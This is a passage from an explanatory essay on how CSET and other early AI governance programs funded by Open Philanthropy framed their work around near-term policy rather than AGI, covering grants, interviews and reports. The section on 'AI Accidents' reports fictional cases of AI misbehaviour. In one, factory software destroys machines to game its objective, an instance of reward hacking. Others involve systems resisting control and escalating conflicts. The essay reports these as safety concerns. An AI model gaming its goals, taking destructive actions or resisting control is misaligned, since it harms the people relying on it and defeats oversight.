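# How early AI governance think tanks avoided talk of AGI, 2016–2020, and how that choice looks now

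## The organisations, their main funder and the terms in dispute

Between 2016 and 2020 the American foundation Open Philanthropy funded a series of new programs on artificial intelligence policy, several of them in Washington. It funded them because it was concerned that very advanced AI, which might be only decades away, could cause a catastrophe. The largest program by far was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In public, CSET and its Washington counterparts worked mainly on existing machine learning, skilled workers, computer chips and national security, and said little about artificial general intelligence (AGI). People in AI policy still argue about whether they were right to leave it out, and can now draw on what happened when governments took up advanced AI.

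Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It made all its grants to the early programs under the old name.

### AGI and transformative AI

Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks at least as well as people can, though definitions vary. The related term "high-level machine intelligence" refers to a system that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. "Superintelligence", as the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it, means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. These ideas were known in Washington, where a White House report had discussed general AI in 2016.

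Open Philanthropy preferred its own term, "transformative AI". In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined this as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that definition leaves a great deal to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed test that AI could pass in several ways. AI would qualify if it could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that itself drives such a transition. It would also qualify if it could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, or behind more than half of world wages, at roughly the cost of employing people. A technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, would count too if it became the main driver of such a transition.

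Almost any AGI would pass this test, but a system could pass it and fall well short of AGI. Karnofsky's example was AI that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments. It might speed up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did and still be unable to do most of what a person can do. Karnofsky wanted the definition to include such systems for two reasons. Their dangers and benefits might differ from those of superintelligence and still deserve attention. His forecast also depended on there being many routes to transformative AI, some of which would not require copying most functions of the human brain. He forecast, with moderate confidence, at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and he was highly confident that a thorough investigation would yield an estimate of at least 1 percent.

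*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) similarly criticises older terms such as AGI for implying that most of the concern is about human-like or very general systems.

Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered the foundation's definition of this broader term misunderstood it. They had heard talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" and thought the term meant a change of that much smaller size. To correct them, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. On these measures, the change after the first industrial revolution was far larger than those during the Black Death and both world wars. An official who heard "transformative AI" could easily have taken it for something milder than AGI.

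Karnofsky, however, introduced the term more than two years before CSET opened, in a public post that discussed it alongside AGI and superintelligence. His stated reasons were about scope and forecasting. CSET's founding documents did not use the term, as the wording of the grant shows, so it would be wrong to treat it as a euphemism invented for Washington.

Near-term framing means presenting AI policy work as concerned with existing systems and decisions due within a few years. It is separate from the choice between the two terms above. An analyst may adopt it because they believe nothing useful can yet be said about the more distant future, or may adopt it while privately thinking mostly about that future. The published work can look the same in both cases, and much of the later quarrel is about which one applied.

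### What the foundation wanted from AI policy work

In 2016 Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the foundation would place a larger bet on this cause that year than on its other focus areas. Two of the foundation's leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, later recalled in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the field was so young that few interventions were obvious. They write that the foundation decided to support academic research, new institutions and training, and to give grantees considerable freedom, including freedom to disagree with the foundation about the risks.

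That is a recollection, but it agrees with Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written in 2020 by Muehlhauser, who led the foundation's grantmaking in this area. He used "AI governance" to cover the norms, laws, policies and institutions, including private ones, that affect how the development and use of AI turn out for society. The aim was to improve the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI, and he repeated that "transformative AI" did not presuppose AGI. He wrote that even narrow systems could do damage on a transformative scale if the United States and Russia automated key parts of nuclear command and control and this led to an unintended nuclear war.

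He focused on a difficulty he called sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether an action, if it succeeds, will do good or harm. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. A footnote shows how this uncertainty can lower a grant's expected value. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. Now suppose the chance of achieving nothing is only 40 percent, and there is a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm. The expected value falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, and each unit costs $50,000. A funder that accepts frequent failure can therefore still be deterred by a modest chance of doing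 harm.

Sign uncertainty, or doubt about whether an action would do good or harm, helps to explain the choice of grants. The foundation funded research into which goals were worth pursuing, recruitment of able people into the field, work on how to gain high assurance in AI systems, and better advice to governments, for which Muehlhauser's examples were CSET and the Wilson Center. He also wrote that much of the funded work would concern "more immediate, tractable issues of AI governance", provided the foundation thought it had a decent chance of eventually helping with transformative AI. Grantees did not have to share the foundation's interest in transformative AI. This matters in judging the programs' candour, because a researcher could take the money, work on present-day systems and have no further purpose to conceal.

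### The programs

Muehlhauser's post ends with a list of 37 grants made from 2015 to 2020 and motivated at least partly by AI governance. He guessed how much of each really supported such work, and put 22 of them above 90 percent. The list runs from career advice for students to a grant to OpenAI. The policy programs that matter most here are these:

| Program | Start | Host | Funder | Sums, 2017–2020 | Stated subject |
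|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | January 2019 | Georgetown University | Open Philanthropy; later also the Hewlett Foundation and others | $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy | Security and emerging technology, beginning with AI |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | 2018, from work funded in 2017 | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Open Philanthropy, Leverhulme Trust, Future of Life Institute | $299,320 (2017) and $429,770 (2018) from Open Philanthropy, plus part of its larger awards to the institute | Global politics of advanced AI |
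| Richard Danzig's outreach and Paul Scharre's AI projects | August 2017 | Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | Open Philanthropy | $400,352 (2018) and $116,744 (2020), after a first grant in 2017 | Technological risk; AI and security |
| AI policy seminars | July 2018 | Wilson Center | Open Philanthropy | $1,264,980 in three grants | AI policy |
| Andrew Lohn's exploratory research | 2020 | RAND Corporation | Open Philanthropy | $30,751 | Methods of AI assurance |

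The Oxford group began with one political scientist, Allan Dafoe. Open Philanthropy first supported his research through Yale, then gave Oxford £323,646 when he moved there. Both grants describe the subject as the global politics of "advanced artificial intelligence", which is more explicit than anything in the titles of the Washington grants. A larger package of awards to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre on long-range risks to humanity, also helped the institute hire for its governance program, according to Open Philanthropy, though most of that package served other purposes. In the group's first annual report, *Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) Annual Report*, Dafoe also thanked the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute. The group became independent of the institute in June 2021, and EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* says it had received nearly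 $3 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022.

Open Philanthropy's first funding at CNAS, a Washington defence think tank, went to Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. A 2017 grant enabled him to write *Technology Roulette*, a report for the national security community on the risk of losing control of advanced technology. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk* records a renewal that let him present the report's argument to officials in the United States and abroad. Open Philanthropy also funded Paul Scharre's work at CNAS, which its *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects* describes only as "projects related to AI and security".

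The Wilson Center, a policy forum, ran seminars on AI policy. Open Philanthropy hoped the first series would inform decisions in Washington and bring forward influential experts. By the time of the second grant, recorded in Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (February 2020)*, it also hoped to make AI policy more prominent among policymakers. (Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, to which Open Philanthropy recommended grants.) A third grant followed within months, according to Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (June 2020)*.

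Good Ventures lists only one grant to RAND in this period, a small planning grant for Andrew Lohn to look into how one might establish that an AI system will behave as intended. The large sums came in 2023, when Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April and another $10.5 million in October (Open Philanthropy, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*). Similarly, Muehlhauser's 2020 list does not include a three-year grant of $5.1 million to CNAS for AI governance. Excluding the first Danzig grant and the institute-wide money at Oxford, the sums in the table for all recipients other than CSET total about $2.5 million, and CSET received more than twenty times as much.

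### The case for the CSET grant

Open Philanthropy explained its reasoning in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It said that government decisions about funding and regulation could greatly alter both the benefits and the risks of AI, in ways that depended on details hard to foresee in 2019. If progress continued, governments would face more of these decisions. Well-informed officials might choose better, so giving them good advice over many years was a way to affect long-term outcomes without first knowing which policy was right. This kind of grant is attractive to a funder worried about sign uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about whether an action will do good or harm.

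The second part of the argument came from Danzig, who held that national security officials paid too much attention to technological superiority, which is not the same as security. Being ahead of a rival does not prevent accidents or deal with what Danzig called emergent effects, which appear in a whole system and cannot be found in any one component. He cited the First World War as a product of such effects. Open Philanthropy thought that some of the most important risks from advanced AI were of these kinds, including arms races and the temptation to strike first with a weapon one might otherwise lose, and that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make them much worse. The foundation had paid for the report it was drawing on, so Danzig's agreement shows that a former Navy Secretary was willing to make the argument, but does little to show that the national security establishment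 had reached it independently.

The choice of leader mattered a great deal. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the US intelligence community's research organisation, and the foundation considered him unusually attentive to risks from new technology. Helen Toner, its first director of strategy, had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy and then studied the Chinese AI field from Beijing as an affiliate of the Oxford group.

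Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that the risks of advanced AI were speculative and poorly understood, so useful advice might be impossible so early, and that attention from CSET might lead to premature regulation. It still called the grant an excellent bet, because its approach accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes.

Open Philanthropy placed the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", and the grant page uses the term "advanced AI" but not "AGI" or "transformative AI". In describing the focus area, however, Open Philanthropy writes of risks that could reach the level of a global catastrophe and of machines that might outperform people in "many or nearly all intellectual domains", which amounts to AGI. Readers could therefore have found the motive on the foundation's website, where Karnofsky's post had been available since 2016. By contrast, Muehlhauser's short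 2019 announcement, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, describes a think tank on security and emerging technologies and does not mention AI. CSET staff reviewed the grant page before publication, so it is good evidence of what both parties were willing to say publicly, but weaker evidence of what they discussed privately.

### Later grants and other donors

Accounts of CSET's funding give totals from $55 million to more than $100 million, mostly because they date from different times. Open Philanthropy added $8 million to its initial $55 million in January 2021. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records a further $38.92 million over three years. CSET announced an increase of $42 million that month, bringing its total above $100 million for 2019 to 2025, and The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, reported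 the same figures. CSET's figure probably includes a separate $3.33 million grant, listed by Good Ventures, for a study of risky research in the biosciences, which would bring the increase to $42.25 million. The four grants total $105.25 million, of which $101.92 million fell under the foundation's AI program.

The foundation had written in 2019 that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. It still made the August 2021 grant after he had gone, when Dewey Murdick, formerly CSET's head of data science, was director.

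Most of this was safety-motivated funding, meaning grants made to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI, whatever the grantee works on. The bioscience grant was not, and neither was some of the money from other funders. In November 2019 the Hewlett Foundation gave $2 million over two years for CSET's program on AI and cybersecurity. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* gives the purpose as studying AI in offensive and defensive cyber operations, along with the risk of accidents in them. CSET later received $500,000 for the same program from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which wanted to support diverse talent and democratic ideals in cybersecurity. Part of CSET's near-term work therefore had sponsors who wanted to fund that work specifically, but their gifts were small beside the founding grant. CSET's *Funding Policy* page lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor above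 $10 million.

Toner, who helped found the centre, became its interim executive director in September 2025. In its annual report, CSET (2026) lists Google.org, Hewlett and Eric Schmidt among its 2025 donors, but does not list Open Philanthropy under either of its names.

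## What the early programs published and what they left unsaid

In July 2019, six months after CSET opened, Toner, its director of strategy, gave a long interview about it to Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. Wiblin and Keiran Harris published the interview as *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (2019). Wiblin told listeners that CSET's largest donor also supported 80,000 Hours. For background, he referred them to an earlier episode in which Dafoe had discussed how governments might adapt to transformative AI. Few listeners would have found talk of AGI strange.

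Wiblin asked Toner to suppose that researchers built machine learning systems that could learn language and general principles of reasoning, then act in unfamiliar areas as people do. He asked whether people at CSET or in Washington thought about that possibility. Toner replied that it was "not something that I consider in my day job", though it was interesting to read about at weekends. She said that people in Washington had a healthy scepticism about the idea, and that it fell outside CSET's remit because CSET wanted its work to be useful for near-term decisions.

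Her answer was about CSET's job. She did not say such systems were impossible or distant, and Wiblin did not ask when she expected them.

### Electricity, statistics and China

Toner preferred to compare AI with electricity. Electricity changed armies' communications, transport and supply chains as well as making electric weapons possible, and she expected AI to spread through institutions in a similar way. To people who pictured AI as a piece of equipment, she suggested replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" and seeing whether the sentence still made sense, a test she thought came from Ryan Calo of the University of Washington. A government can try to keep a rocket design within its borders, but it would struggle to do the same with statistics.

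Both comparisons describe a general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses throughout the economy, whereas general intelligence is a property of a single system. Toner pointed out that it is odd to ask who will get electricity first, because the important questions are who uses it, how widely and for what. Asking who will get AGI first might be very sensible if one system could do most intellectual work. An official who accepted the electricity comparison would therefore have been less inclined to picture a single decisive invention. Wiblin said that the more AI resembled electricity, the less sure he was that anyone in 2019 could change how it turned out in the long run. Toner said she had not thought about this as much as she would have liked.

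China and immigration took up much of the rest of the interview. Toner had recently testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to examine the risks of engagement with China. She mainly argued that AI researchers share almost everything openly, so attempts to lock their work inside the United States would fail and drive some of the best researchers abroad. She agreed with Wiblin that, politics aside, admitting more AI scientists was the obvious step. Given the politics, CSET was looking for changes that agencies could make without new legislation. She also thought it premature to focus the discussion on AI weapons, because current machine learning systems were brittle, easy to fool and badly suited to a battlefield.

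Toner's colleague Elsa Kania, a CSET research fellow, came slightly closer to the subject of AGI in *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative*, a Future of Life Institute podcast the two recorded soon after a group in China issued the Beijing AI Principles. Kania said that people used to ask her constantly who was winning the race for AI. She would ask whether they meant a race to build something like AGI or a rivalry over which country could make the best use of AI across its economy and society. She left the question open, then explained why she disliked the word "race" altogether.

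### CSET's reports, 2019–2021

Early CSET reports carried a standard statement of the centre's purpose. According to the version in Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold's *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce* (2019), the centre would spend its first two years on the effects of progress in AI and advanced computing. That wording would have allowed work on AGI, but the reports mostly covered narrower subjects.

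One topic was the supply of skilled people. In December 2019 CSET published a study of international students with AI-related degrees, using career data on 2,000 recent AI doctoral graduates and immigration records for 43,000 AI professionals. Two-thirds of graduate students in these fields at American universities came from abroad. More than 80 percent of the international students who earned AI doctorates stayed in the country for at least five years, and the study found no sign that this share had fallen. The immigration system threatened to reduce it. By one estimate, an Indian graduate with an AI doctorate who applied for permanent residence could expect to wait about 50 years. The study's recommendations included writing into law the program that lets foreign graduates work temporarily after their studies, and lifting numerical caps for graduates in demand.

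CSET's work on computer chips started from Toner's point to the commission that governments cannot easily contain AI research. CSET's *AI Chips*, published in April 2020, argues that general-purpose AI software, datasets and algorithms make poor targets for export controls, which require a government licence to sell certain goods or technology abroad. The remaining option was to control hardware. Chips designed for AI can be tens or even thousands of times faster and more efficient than ordinary processors at training and running AI systems, and a thousandfold gain in efficiency equals about 26 years of Moore's Law improvement in ordinary processors. Developers at the frontier therefore could not do without these chips, and the United States and a few allies controlled most of the supply chain. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, had already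 singled out the photolithography machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only companies in the Netherlands and Japan sold the machines China needed to make chips with features of 45 nanometres or less.

The chip work was about competition with China, but a reader worried about AGI could have used its analysis almost unchanged. If leading systems need enormous amounts of specialised computing, whoever controls the chips has some control over who can build those systems. This would also be true of AGI if developers built it in the same way.

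CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, also from 2020, introduced policymakers to modern AI, which it explained as the product of data, algorithms and computing power. Its main example was GPT-3, a text generator OpenAI built that year. OpenAI's engineers filtered almost a trillion words down to about 540 gigabytes of writing, designed an algorithm with about 175 billion learned parameters to predict the next word, and ran it on powerful computers for days. The author warned officials against being slow to see what AI could do and against overlooking what it could not yet do "despite its hype". The example now looks well chosen, because GPT-3's successors are among the systems that later made AGI a practical subject for governments.

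CSET was interested in safety from its first months. In May 2019 it urged the National Institute of Standards and Technology to work on technical standards for safe and reliable AI and to develop a national facility for testing AI systems. It covered safety more fully in 2021, beginning with the overview in its series *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. The overview sorts problems into three categories: robustness (a system keeps working safely in unfamiliar conditions), assurance (people can analyse and understand it) and specification (its behaviour matches what its designers intended).

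Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, illustrated these categories with fictional stories. In one, American missile-defence software mistakes an unusual glare over the Bering Strait for missile launches and fires interceptors. Chinese commanders believe they are under attack and order a retaliatory strike. In another, the managers of a chip factory tell their software to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line. The software melts down the factory's lithography machines, because with no chips to package there will be no outages. Arnold and Toner cite laboratory cases of the same behaviour, known as reward hacking, in which a system follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose.

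The second story resembles the thought experiments that people worried about AGI had used for years, but it is set in a factory rather than the whole world. The brief goes further in one sentence, where Arnold and Toner write that an AI system "might even actively resist being controlled", either by design or through a strategy it learned in training. Their example is an autopilot whose stabilisation feature overrides the pilots. The scenario is modelled on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an aircraft that used no machine learning.

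| Publication | Date | Systems and period in view | Mention of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET on international AI graduates | December 2019 | Existing visa rules; demand for workers over the "foreseeable future" | None in the executive summary |
| CSET, *AI Chips* | April 2020 | Current chips and the slowing of Moore's Law | None in the summary |
| CSET, *The AI Triad* | 2020 | Deep learning as it then stood | None in the introduction |
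| CSET, *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, overview | 2021 | Machine learning as its use spreads to critical settings | None in the introduction |
| Arnold and Toner, *AI Accidents* | July 2021 | AI that "already exists or likely soon will" | None |

*AI Accidents* covers a longer period than it first appears to. Arnold and Toner expected institutions to keep old AI systems running long after better ones were available, just as banks and federal agencies still run programs in COBOL, a language from around 1960. A machine learning model built in 2020 might still be in use decades later. They were considering the long-term use of existing technology, whereas a study of AGI would have to consider technology that did not yet exist.

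CNAS's main statement on AI from this period, *The American AI Century* (2019), has a similar emphasis. In its foreword, the former deputy defense secretary Robert Work placed AI among several technologies, including 5G and synthetic biology, that were reshaping military and economic life. He thought AI would perhaps have the widest effects of them all, and he listed the countries investing in it. CNAS has since published a report called *Superpowers and AGI* (2026).

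### Where general AI did appear

Dafoe's group at Oxford, by contrast, wrote openly about advanced AI. It was the main subject of his August 2018 research agenda, which discussed systems that match or exceed human abilities, the danger that a race between states or companies would lead them to sacrifice safety, and the institutions that could govern such systems well. The agenda also covered labour displacement, surveillance and shifts in national power, so Dafoe evidently did not think scholars had to choose between nearer and more distant problems. But he was writing mainly for researchers. When Wiblin asked Toner about other places to work, she said the Oxford group looked at issues that were a little bigger-picture and more global than CSET's.

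*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published six months before Dafoe's agenda, came partly from the same circle but took a different approach. It grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford and had 26 authors, including Toner, from 14 institutions. It covered only AI that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or was plausible within the next five years. This limit excluded most discussion of AGI without implying anything about whether AGI would come. The report also stated this limit explicitly, which CSET's reports on visas and chips had no particular reason to do.

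The authors found prediction hard even over such a short period. They had discussed the use of machine learning to fake video for political purposes, but Toner recalled in the 2019 interview that the first videos faked this way, which appeared between the workshop and publication, were pornography. She also regretted that the word "malicious" had left out surveillance by governments, because the authors wanted a report with clear villains that almost everyone could support. After seeing how China used AI in Xinjiang, she thought that exclusion would be much harder to defend.

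Inside CSET, general AI came up mainly in studies of China. *China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2020) examined work on brain-inspired AI, mapping the brain's connections and linking brains to computers. Its abstract says that China had been trying since 2016 to merge AI with neuroscience, and recommends that the US government create a unit to monitor foreign science through open sources. *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021) told officers and defence officials that China hoped to gain a "first-mover advantage" by modelling human cognition. It also notes that Chinese planners had taken up the subject by 2016, when a notice on national innovation programs included brain science and brain-inspired research in its list of major projects but left out AI.

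CSET later began to mention the subject in its titles. The subtitle of *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) refers to monitoring China's paths to "general" AI. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, also from CSET, traces the aim to China's 2017 national AI plan, which names general AI as a key to dominating the field. CSET's *Summary* of that study calls AGI the "holy grail" of AI and reports that credible Chinese scholars take pursuing it seriously. CSET has also profiled a state-backed institute in Beijing that openly aims at AGI.

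These studies are an exception, and they show that AGI was not a forbidden word at CSET. But the ones that name general AI most plainly date from 2022 or later, even though CSET's China specialists knew the 2017 plan well by 2019, since Kania had helped to organise its translation into English. The studies also treat general AI as something that a rival state wants and that Washington should therefore watch, which is a familiar concern for a security think tank. Open Philanthropy had entered the field because of a different question, whether anyone, American or Chinese, could keep control of such a system.

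CSET (2021) also took a long view without relying on AGI. Its report on national power compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which had changed what makes a country strong, and noted that such broad effects appear more slowly than those of a new military tactic such as Blitzkrieg. Karnofsky had used the same comparison to define transformative AI, but CSET used it to make an argument about the sources of national strength, and the report's definition of AI is broad enough to cover very ordinary software.

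### Four explanations for the silence

The Washington programs may have written so little about AGI because their staff did not expect it soon, because officials had no use for the subject, because people held back on purpose, or because they expressed the same concern in other words. Several of these reasons could be true at once, and the evidence for them differs a good deal between organisations.

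Some evidence from the time suggests that expectations at CSET were modest. In 2019 Toner thought that excitement about AI in Washington was running slightly too high. She also said that CSET wanted to be free to change subject if AI were to "do a bit of a blockchain" and lose its relevance within two years, although she guessed that it would not. Someone who was sure that AGI was a few years away would hardly have talked like this. But she also endorsed the saying that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short term and underestimate what it will do in the long term, and she gave no estimate for AGI. Her remarks are therefore much better evidence of how she saw the next few years than of how she saw the next thirty. They also don't establish what her colleagues thought. Toner did comment on her staff's views in 2025, but that was six years later. For CNAS, the Wilson Center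 and RAND, the published grants and reports contain no staff forecasts.

The best-documented explanation for CSET's focus is that it worked on what officials wanted. Toner gave this reason when Wiblin asked about general AI, and she returned to it several times. Many topics came from conversations with policymakers, which in 2019 were largely about competition with China. When the US-China commission sent her questions in advance, she could answer them from drafts that CSET staff had already written. CSET and the Bipartisan Policy Center also prepared *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* in consultation with members of Congress Robin Kelly and Will Hurd.

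Demand from officials cannot be the whole explanation. Toner described most of CSET's work as longer-term projects that the centre chose itself, with staff deciding the framing and the exact question. With five years of secure funding, CSET could raise at least a few subjects that nobody had asked about, as it did with Chinese brain research. The evidence of what officials cared about also comes from Toner, not from the officials themselves.

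The idea that people held back on purpose has the weakest support in documents from the time. None of the reports described above records a decision to avoid AGI, and neither does Toner's interview. The closest evidence is Open Philanthropy's worry about premature regulation, which concerned the timing of rules and not what CSET could say. Two passages in the interview show that Toner and her co-authors did sometimes weigh what to say in public. They had framed the 2018 report so that almost everyone could support it, and she told Wiblin that she thought about how far to censor herself on Chinese politics because some opinions might lose her access to the country. Neither passage concerns AGI, so they make it plausible that people in this field made similar calculations about AGI but don't show that they did. The evidence for an actual understanding that one should not press the subject on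 officials comes from what participants recalled later and what critics have inferred.

The remaining possibility is that the programs had the concern all along but expressed it in different language. The documents support this fairly well for CSET and CNAS, at least for the ideas. Danzig, at CNAS, had written about loss of control and emergent effects. In their joint paper, the Bipartisan Policy Center and CSET warned that competition could push governments to deploy poorly understood systems and so cause "accidents, failures, and unintended escalation". The missile-defence story in *AI Accidents* resembles Muehlhauser's example of automated nuclear command, so by the foundation's own standard CSET was writing about the foundation's central concern, using a scenario that did not require AGI. Lohn's research at RAND concerned assurance, one of CSET's three categories of safety problem.

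Arnold and Toner credit their three categories to safety researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, who had developed them for technical work. CSET did not invent this language to make AGI acceptable in Washington. It also borrowed the comparison in its December 2021 brief on specification, which likens badly specified AI to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, where people get what they asked for and not what they wanted. The source is a 2014 comment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who was writing about the danger from highly capable machines. CSET applied the comparison to machine learning in general. The brief explained the mechanism, and readers who followed the reference would also have found Russell's larger worry.

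*AI Accidents* conveys only part of the worry about AGI. Arnold and Toner's central claim is that modern AI is fragile: it lacks common sense, breaks down in unfamiliar conditions and is easy to deceive. Most of the accidents they describe happen because a system is not capable enough, and better engineering might prevent many of them. People who fear AGI mainly fear a very capable system with the wrong aim. The software that melts the lithography machines is an example, though it bankrupts only one company. An official who read the paper in 2021 would have had sound reasons to fund testing and safety research, but could easily have concluded that the danger would shrink as the technology improved.

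## The case for giving policymakers near-term, concrete analysis

The argument for near-term work starts with officials' working conditions. In a 2019 interview published by Wiblin and Harris, Toner described people in government who were overworked and covered many subjects, with no time to study each one. When they had to deal with a highly technical subject such as AI, they found it hard to tell good analysis from oversimplified clichés. They still had to decide whether to fund the technology, regulate it, buy it for the armed forces or leave it alone.

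Policymakers can use a specific proposal much more easily than a theory. Toner expected most of CSET's value to come from having time to find out how things currently worked and what the alternatives were, rather than from brilliant new ideas. On immigration, for example, CSET staff were looking at the conditions attached to particular visas, the path from student status to permanent residence, and how the organisations that screen applicants spend their money. An official could then take three changes from the resulting paper and make them. CSET also quickly answered narrower questions from agencies.

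Useful work of this kind earns trust. Asked how to be taken seriously in Washington, Toner recommended knowing the subject, finding out what the other person was looking for and helping them get it. A new report also gave CSET a good excuse to contact officials. Such help can be modest. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, an interview from late 2025, she described an agency that was deciding which terms to use in an influential policy document. The agency told CSET that the centre's short guide to "generative AI" and related terms had directly influenced the result.

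The last step in the argument is that officials who trust an adviser on ordinary questions will listen to that adviser when a much bigger one comes up. Toner came close to saying this in 2019, though without mentioning AGI. She cited Robert Caro's account of the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which Robert Kennedy influenced the decisions because he was thinking more about civilians than others in the room. She added that anyone who builds a career around the chance of such a moment will probably never get one.

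In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) told readers concerned with the long term that research produces assets to draw on later, when an important decision has to be made. These include written answers, competent advisers, and the advisers' credibility and connections. He guessed that assets other than written work made up about 80 percent of the value of AI governance research. He thought any detailed plan for the international control of AI drawn up many years ahead was almost certain to fail. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard see why the world would need to control them. But when governments tried to do so in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on Soviet-American bargaining, espionage, technical details and the beliefs of a few individuals. Dafoe concluded that the field needed experts who could adapt wide knowledge to events and whom people in power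 already trusted.

### Two precedents

When Wiblin asked for a past success that CSET could learn from, Toner named RAND's work in the early Cold War. RAND's analysts thought through what nuclear weapons meant for strategy and eventually described mutually assured destruction as a stable arrangement. Neither side gains by striking first if the other can still destroy it in response.

The RAND precedent partly supports near-term work, because RAND was advising a government about a weapon the government already had. But RAND also studied the worst that weapon could do, in a kind of war nobody had fought. A think tank that followed RAND's full example would have studied the extreme outcomes of AI as well as visas and chips. A fair objection is that there was no AGI to study in 2019.

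Open Philanthropy's 2020 account of its grants, written by Muehlhauser, opens with a different nuclear example. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons. Ashton Carter, who co-wrote its report, briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, then stayed to draft a bill with their staff. Nunn recalled that it took three or four weeks to build a consensus among senators. By 2013 the resulting program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Expert analysis was ready when politicians needed it, as it should be under the argument from trust. But the senators were already working on a similar scheme, and nobody had to persuade them that the Soviet Union was collapsing. Muehlhauser used the case only to show how much technology policy can achieve and did not suggest that the risks of AI were similar.

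Dafoe's version of the argument also depends on building a field of people who care about long-term questions. He quoted Eisenhower's maxim that plans are useless but planning is indispensable, and said he had learned a lot about international control by trying to work it out. A think tank that never tries won't learn those lessons, however much officials trust it. A defender of CSET could answer that Dafoe's group did this thinking in Oxford while CSET built access in Washington. That division of labour is reasonable if ideas pass from one place to the other, and Toner, a former affiliate of the Oxford group, was well placed to pass them on. The argument also assumes that trust leads to results, which can be checked against CSET's record on chips, immigration and government staffing.

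### Measures that help with or without AGI

A second argument for near-term work, one that does not depend on trust, concerns measures that would make both existing systems and AGI safer. An analyst can recommend such a measure solely for its effect on existing systems, and people worried about AGI still get something they want.

Open Philanthropy relied on this reasoning when it said it would fund immediate, tractable work whether or not the grantee cared about transformative AI. It also had a practical reason, since funding only people who shared its focus would have left it few to choose from. Muehlhauser acknowledged that relatively few people in AI governance had that focus, and he thought their reasons understandable because the issues were speculative, lay beyond most organisations' planning horizons and might be impossible to forecast even in outline.

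Dafoe went further, arguing that ordinary AI could itself contribute to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. For instance, better sensors and automated analysis of satellite images might make a country's nuclear forces more vulnerable to a first strike, and so make nuclear war more likely. On this view, someone who mainly fears extinction has a direct reason to study military sensors. In slides from a 2019 talk (Future of Life Institute, 2019), Dafoe defined policy work as translating long-term goals into "concrete near-term policy actions".

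Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrowed the term "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law for this kind of cooperation, in which people support the same policy without agreeing on why. They were addressing a research community that seemed divided between those worried about present problems, such as facial recognition and biased algorithms, and those worried about far more capable systems. They argued that similar collaboration had been key to the policy successes of earlier expert communities, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021). A person worried about AGI could support a near-term recommendation on this basis, but that is no reason to leave AGI out of the discussion, because such an agreement can work well even when everyone knows everyone else's reasons.

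### The advice to NIST

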